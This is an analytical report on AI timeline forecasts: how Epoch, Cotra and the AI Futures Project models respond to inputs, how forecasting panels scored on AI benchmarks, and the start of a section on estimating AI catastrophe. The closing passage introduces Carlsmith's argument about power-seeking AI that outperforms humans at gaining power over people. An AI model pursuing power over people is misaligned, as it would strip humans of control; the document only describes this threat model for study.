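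The judgments in Epoch's review overlap with the models too. Cotra's personal forecast, which had 17% of the weight among the judgments, came from an updated version of her model, and another forecaster, Holden Karnofsky, drew on several of the models. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent, so they treat the shared move toward earlier dates as stronger evidence. They probably overstate this independence, because the people who answer surveys and trade in markets can read the models and have seen the same AI progress. Sarma and colleagues also note that nobody has systematically and independently replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model.

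### Changing the inputs but keeping the model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and 89 experts. Some of the questions closely matched inputs to the Direct Approach. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023) replaced Epoch's values for those inputs with the forecasters' answers and left the rest of the model unchanged.

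| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
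| Model's chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own estimate of that chance | | 3.75% | 16% |

The median was 29 years later with the superforecasters' inputs and 16 years later with the experts'. Growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

The last two rows separate disagreement about these inputs from disagreement about other things. The superforecasters' inputs lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2070 by 23 percentage points, from 76% to 53%. But their own estimate was below 4%, which leaves a gap of 49 points. For the experts, their inputs account for 11 points, and the remaining gap is also 49.

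Some of the remaining gap comes from inputs that the tournament didn't cover, above all the compute required. The gap also depends on the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. When the question was about AI that could fully substitute for human labor, the superforecasters' estimate for 2070 rose to 13%. Their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave 15% growth only a 3% chance by 2100. Even so, the size of the gap and comments during the tournament suggest that most of them would have rejected the model itself.

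The same team, Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, repeated the test with Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using the superforecasters' median answers. Together, the two tests resemble a small model intercomparison.

| Median date | Modelers' own inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 |
| Biological anchors | 2050 | About 2090 |

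The right-hand column is the better comparison of the models because both use the same forecasters' answers. The 25-year difference comes mainly from how each model estimates the compute required. Changing the inputs had a larger effect, of 29 years in one model and about 40 in the other. In Cotra's model, too, spending mattered most. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years.

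The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch soon estimated that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in 2022. The late dates in the right-hand column depend on the superforecasters' inputs, so they are poor forecasts, though they still show how sensitive the models are to those inputs. Forecasters can check a spending prediction within a year or two, but must wait until someone builds transformative AI to check an estimate of the compute it needs.

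## The AI Futures Model: three estimates of automated coding combined in 2026

Epoch AI's 2023 review combined several groups' forecasts at a single point in time. The AI Futures Project has instead kept revising one model. Since August 2026, it has used that model to estimate the date of automated coding in three ways and pooled the results.

The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental work, follows by the end of that year. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which moves the median but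 not the peak.

The scenario came with a timeline model for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than Automated Coder (AC). The model's median was December 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 2030 as his own median because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about.

### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Brendan Halstead's median |
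|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The December 2025 model moved the dates later, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up of research before full coding automation, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Every revision since has moved them earlier. In April 2026 the forecasters changed their inputs after new measurements of AI capabilities, and in August they added two methods. The November revision, which concerns a more demanding milestone, followed METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

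### Time horizons

Until August the model had only one way of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. It used METR's time horizon, which rates a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. If the horizon is H today, AC requires R, and the horizon doubles every d months, then:

months to wait = d × log₂(R/H)

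In April the AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added data from three new AI models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his requirement for AC from three years of work to one year. One of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The table starts from that figure in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

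| Horizon that AC requires | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| One year of work | January 2031 | September 2029 |

Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 was over a year earlier than any of these dates. The rest of the difference comes from other parts of the model, above all the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each took 10% less time, starting from 4 months, the horizon would reach a year of work in May 2028. It would become infinite in June 2029, so even a requirement of a million years would be met by then.

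The best-known outside criticism of the April 2025 model is titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and faster-than-exponential growth was one of its main targets. Lifland released a revised model in June 2025, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. Besides the disagreement about how much the growth will accelerate, it is unclear what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. When Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one, the only reason he gave was how impressive Opus 4.6 was. *We need Git for AI Timelines* cites this in calling for forecasters to log each change and its reasons.

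The measurements are noisy too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks and the best models can do nearly all of its tasks. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate.

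Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Requiring a horizon as long as a year may already allow for some of the gap, since automating a one-week task doesn't take an AI that can work alone for a year. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and a high requirement can't correct for a wrong growth rate.

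### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. Their simple version needs three inputs, the current uplift u, the uplift U at which AC arrives, and the doubling time d:

months to wait = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's median inputs as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19, and that takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts AC in May 2028. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

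| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months to wait | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

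The target uplift matters least, which is the forecasters' main reason for preferring uplift to time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters much more, but researchers could in principle measure it today. The value of 1.2 comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The value of 4 is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026.

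The doubling time comes from Anthropic surveys as well. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the AI model behind the second figure was unusually capable for its date. They acknowledge that employees probably exaggerate, but Kokotajlo replies that exaggeration would not affect the growth rate unless it was increasing. This is right if everyone overstates the gain by the same factor, but the two surveys covered different people. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

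The full model replaces the simple exponential with a range of coding tasks that AI automates as it becomes more capable. It includes how AI affects the speed of AI research and how the growth of computing power and research staff is expected to change. In this version, uplift grows roughly exponentially until AC is close and then accelerates.

### Revenue, and the pooled forecast

The third anchor uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is now rising by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

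They then have to guess a company's revenue when it first has an AC. If that were 30 times today's revenue, the wait would be 25 months with fivefold yearly growth, 21 with sevenfold and 18 with tenfold. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on factors besides capability, such as profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters account for these only through their choice of inputs.

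Each forecaster runs the model once with each anchor and combines the three distributions in a weighted mixture, which is another name for a linear pool. Uplift gets the most weight. Time horizons are easier to measure, but the forecasters know less about what horizon AC requires, and revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability. As in Epoch's review, the weights are judgments, not the result of past scores. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever he thinks the model leaves out. The August forecasts after these adjustments were:

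| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% quantiles for AC are only five months apart, while their 90% quantiles are 40 years apart. They therefore agreed that AC could arrive very soon but disagreed about how long it might take if it didn't. Pooling their forecasts with equal weights gives about a two-thirds chance of AC before January 2030.

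### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also uses its old scenario, *AI 2027*, to forecast. For each quantity the scenario predicted, such as benchmark scores, revenue and uplift, the group calculates how fast the real value has changed compared with the prediction. If a quantity took 16 months to rise as much as it did in 12 months of the scenario, its pace is 75%.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. Different ways of averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse measure. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

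The scenario reaches full coding automation about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives the new date.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding automation arrives |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

This calculation assumes that the pace will stay the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay progress somewhat, leaving aside any speed-up from AI.

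Publishing checkable predictions and returning to them is more than most AI forecasters have done, but the grade is much less informative than a FluSight score. The group grades itself, and in August it dropped some older predictions and changed how it estimated uplift. Uplift was well behind most other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began. Public attention to AI was even further behind, and the forecasters wonder if they chose the wrong survey to measure it. The main limitation is that the pace compares only one story with events, so it can't show whether the group's probabilities were calibrated, as a proper score over many forecasts could.

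The group judges the scenario's written predictions separately. It considers the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate because it predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects, and the group has seen no sign of this. The scenario also estimated that Chinese AI would be about six months behind, which is close to the seven months the ECI suggests.

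### What the anchors' agreement shows

Kokotajlo wrote in August that all three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. The grading of *AI 2027* pointed to a similar date. He had guessed the inputs and then seen what dates the model produced, rather than working out the dates in advance.

The three methods still have a great deal in common. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them, and they use the same equations for how AI speeds up AI research and the same data on the growth of computing power. Halstead describes that data as somewhat rough, and nobody had updated it since the previous December. If effective compute grew half as fast as the model assumes, all three dates would move later together and could still agree. The fourth estimate comes from the scenario, which Kokotajlo helped write.

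The three forecasters also did not choose their inputs independently. Kokotajlo's evidence suggested an uplift doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he used 5 months, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. The group says its members otherwise tried not to look at results first, but may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

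The forecasts seem to depend more on the forecaster than on the anchor. Kokotajlo's three anchors gave similar dates, while Lifland's median from the same model was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. Agreement between methods applied by the same forecaster does little to rule out errors in that person's judgment.

The anchors do use different data, and METR's test tasks, employees' opinions and company revenue can go wrong in different ways. A flaw in METR's longest tasks would not change what customers pay, and exaggeration in a survey would not change benchmark scores. Similar dates therefore make it less likely that a quirk in one data source is responsible for the forecast. This reduces the worry about the choice of anchor, but not about what the anchors share. If the errors of the three dates had a correlation of 0.6, like those of the COVID-19 case models, the three would be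 worth about 1.4 independent estimates.

The linear pool is already narrower when its components agree. Narrowing the forecast further makes sense only if the components' errors are at least partly independent, and this assumption is the least supported part of the argument.

Halstead made the opposite adjustment. He thought his model results were too confident, so he lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His reasons included unknown errors and the possibility that AI's reliability and alignment will improve more slowly than its technical skill. Lifland also moved his dates later because of unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He moved them less than he had in 2025 because he considered the new model better tested.

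The record of epidemic models favors Halstead's response over Kokotajlo's. Single models in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub were badly overconfident, and even the pool's intervals were too narrow. The AI Futures Model is more like a single team's model with three settings than like a hub. However, the epidemic record supports widening forecasts in both directions, while Halstead and Lifland moved probability toward late dates. A model with unknown errors can also predict dates that are too late.

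### The November surprise

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

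The three anchors had agreed with each other, but the model seems to have been wrong about something they all depended on. The measurement is uncertain, though. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives the forecasters' figure of 1.7, but raising 1.4 to the same power gives only 1.3. Outsiders can't determine which estimate is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

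The forecasters' filtered version of the model keeps only the runs that match the new estimate, so it has a weakness similar to that of screening climate models by observed warming. If fewer than 4% of runs reach a speed-up of 1.7, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 do. The new forecast depends on those few runs, in which AI research accelerates unusually fast, and will be too early if something else caused the acceleration.

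Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the acceleration may have another cause. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Tadepalli considers compute for experiments a likely cause. He also points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research. It is not evidence about how quickly automated researchers would produce AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

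Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several simpler extrapolations, most of which also point to 2027. One extends a chart of how much of Anthropic's research is automated, which gives late 2027. Another extends the rising research speed-up per ECI point, which gives July or December 2027 depending on how much automation there was a year earlier. These methods are even less independent than the August anchors, because so much of their evidence comes from one company. The forecasters haven't settled on why their model was wrong, and they call their analysis of the question highly preliminary.

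## Two forecasting panels on AI: what their short-range questions showed

The AI Futures Project forecasts with one model and grades its own predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to many people and scores their answers against outcomes. Its two large panels that cover AI are a tournament held in 2022 and a monthly survey that began in 2025. Most of the panels' AI questions are still open, but a few now have answers.

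### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts whose answers the institute later put into Epoch's and Cotra's models. Most of the experts worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.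 The questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to threats to human survival by 2100. The institute pooled the answers by taking the median.

### The monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Its first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Each survey asks five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and everyone can win prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scores.

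Panelists give a probability for an event and usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for a quantity. The institute's headline figure is the median of the experts' medians, but Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each expert's three quantiles and mix the curves, which produces a linear pool. When the panel forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the linear pool ran from 7% to 35%. The first range is about 70% as wide as the second because it leaves out much of the disagreement between experts.

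The panel weights its members by their backgrounds, not their past accuracy. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those on the original invitation list. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% compared with 18%. The institute adjusts the weights to correct such imbalances and says this hardly changes the results. It can't correct for differences it doesn't measure, and only about 7% of the people on its expanded lists took part.

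An early question asked what share of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

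### What the tournament missed

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well AI would do on all four benchmarks below. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

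| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' 43.5% was barely an error, and events with a 20% chance happen often. The direction of the errors is more informative, because AI did better than expected every time. Sarma and colleagues mention that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in earlier contests, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023.

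The tournament's participants expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

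Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Pooling the forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, enough to move a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile if accuracy follows a bell curve. Individuals did not beat either of two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The pooled forecast may have beaten the no-change baseline, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

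These baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. But pooling could not make the AI forecasts accurate either, because most participants erred in the same direction.

### Accuracy and views about risk

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had held distinctive views about long-run risk, a hub could have given those views more weight. The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, but the accuracy scores don't show which group was closer to the truth.

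This result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also hides part of any real link, because a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 and could easily be missed. The accuracy scores also cover subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so they only indirectly measure how well someone understands AI.

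More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Scoring the monthly panel

The monthly panel is younger, and its most interesting outcomes are still provisional.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by the end of 2025 | 31% | 29% by August 2025 |
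| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and its first three tiers range from advanced undergraduate level to problems for specialists. When the panel made its forecasts, the best AI had solved 19% of the problems in those tiers. By August 2025 the record had passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year, 27%, and was close to the experts'. Both forecasts therefore left little or no room for progress in the last four months of 2025. The experts' median forecasts were 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Those figures look low now that AI is helping to prove famous conjectures.

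The same thing happened with METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about them between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Until then, the longest had been 1.5 hours. The new figure was near the median forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

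The experts' longer-range answer looks worse. They gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would have to double about once every three years to reach eight hours that late. The AI Futures Project's forecasters were using a doubling time of 4 to 5.5 months. The superforecasters' median for the same milestone was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

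### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven math problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when the panel made its forecasts. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

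The panel's question may still take time to resolve, because it requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay Institute says that a computer check alone doesn't meet the prize rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. The panel's question doesn't require Clay to award the prize. But if Clay hasn't reported a solution by December 31, 2027, the answer for that date will be "no", even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026.

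The Brier score is a proper score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better.

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Expert at the 90th percentile | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
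| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Panelists could also give a 10% forecast for two different reasons. Some doubted that AI could help with such problems. Others thought the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, nearly ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. This second group may have been right about the mathematics but wrong about how the rules affected the question, or the reverse.

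The medians for the end of 2027 and 2030, 10% and 20%, are close to what history alone would suggest. One problem had fallen in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of another within t years is:

P = 1 − exp(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. For the first two dates, the median expert gave AI about the same chance of helping with a solution as the historical record implies for a solution of any kind. For 2040 the median expert's figure was higher, at 60%, so the panel seems to have expected AI to make a clear difference only in the 2030s.

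### How many independent outcomes

Together the panels offer seven results about AI capabilities, four from the tournament and three, not yet final, from the monthly survey. Four of the seven are about mathematics. AI becoming good at reasoning sooner than expected could by itself explain nearly all of them.

The formula for the effective number of COVID-19 models can also be used to estimate roughly how many independent outcomes the seven results represent. If the forecasting errors on them had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to 2.5 independent outcomes, and with a correlation of 0.6, to 1.5. Nobody has measured the correlation, but two independent outcomes is a reasonable guess. The panel's further scores on the Millennium question won't add much, because if the Riemann proof counts for 2027, it will also settle the questions for 2030 and 2040, and all three scores will reflect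 the same event.

The number matters to anyone who wants to weight forecasters by their record. Suppose a hub had given the superforecasters and the experts equal weight at the start of the tournament, then updated by Bayes' rule, multiplying each group's weight by the probability it had given to each outcome. The experts gave the four AI results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The product of the four ratios is 65, so after those results the experts would have 65 times the superforecasters' weight.

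| The four results count as | Evidence in favor of the experts | New weight on the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent outcomes | 65 to 1 | 98% |
| Two | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

If the hub treated the results as independent, the superforecasters would have almost no weight in the ensemble. If it treated the results as one outcome, they would have about a quarter of the weight. If it counted all 38 resolved questions, on which the groups were about equally accurate, it would have little reason to depart from equal weights.

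### Why months of debate changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain this.

The institute later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some skeptical, to study why they disagreed. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Again neither side moved much, and the answer to even one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides were much closer on severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, so part of their dispute was about how soon AI will become powerful enough to cause it.

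Another obstacle is that people read the same evidence differently, as the monthly panel's written explanations show. Panelists who gave high odds on the Millennium question saw AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of rapid progress. Others replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One mathematician wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work "at all". Both readings would fit the facts until someone used AI to solve one of the Millennium problems.

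People who agree on how to read the evidence can still disagree widely after seeing it. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of rapid AI progress at 80% and another at 5%. If both see a result that is three times as likely if progress is rapid, Bayes' rule moves the first to 92% and the second to 14%, so the gap widens slightly, from 75 to 79 points. Four independent results like this would bring them to 99.7% and 81%, but the tournament's participants saw very few outcomes during their four months of arguments.

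Time and new evidence may do more than persuasion to narrow disagreement. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the monthly panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This cut the gap between the groups by about half, though nobody had asked them to persuade each other. The ratings can't be checked against what happens, because the institute considers the question too subjective to resolve.

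### Human judgement beside epidemic models

Both panels pool people's forecasts, while AI timeline models usually stay separate. An epidemic hub has tried combining human forecasts with models. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, evaluated 15 sets of forecasts that teams submitted to a joint German and Polish hub in early 2021. One set, EpiExpert, came from human judgement instead of a computer model but had to follow the same format as the rest.

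The hub's main ensemble took the median at each quantile, so EpiExpert had the same influence as any one model. A second ensemble weighted each submission by the inverse of its recent average WIS, which would have given human judgement more influence where it had recently scored well. The main ensemble performed very well compared with the individual submissions, but like most of them, it did not predict the rebound in cases when the Alpha variant spread in March 2021.

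*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) separately scored the human forecasts, which came from a crowd of researchers and volunteers. The crowd's case forecasts beat those of the ensemble of the hub's other models, with an average WIS 0.89 times as large two weeks ahead, although their intervals were too narrow. Its death forecasts did worse than the ensemble's, with a WIS 1.26 times as large.

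A likely reason is that models can use earlier case counts to predict deaths but have no similar guide for predicting cases. People can account for news of new rules, changes in behavior and new variants before anyone has added it to a model. If this explanation is right, human judgement and models are worth combining because they go wrong in different situations.

AI forecasts involve both kinds of problem. A benchmark score that has risen steadily suits a model, and in the tournament even the pooled forecast didn't beat simple trend extrapolation. Whether a government will slow AI development is more a matter for judgement. The monthly panel could enter a trend extrapolation alongside its human forecasts for each question, and the scores would gradually show where each does better. But the COVID-19 crowd forecast only four weeks ahead and could soon check its forecasts against the outcomes,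 so its success is weak evidence for trusting human judgement about the 2040s.

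## Estimates of AI catastrophe: combining probabilities that cannot be scored

Some of the panels' questions about AI benchmarks had answers within a few years, but estimates of AI catastrophe may never be tested in a useful way. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it hasn't done so by 2100, forecasts of 0.3% and 3% will get almost equally good scores. Anyone who combines these estimates therefore has to judge them mainly by how people arrived at them.

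People often call such an estimate "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization.

### How people arrive at a number

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to disaster into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The argument concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

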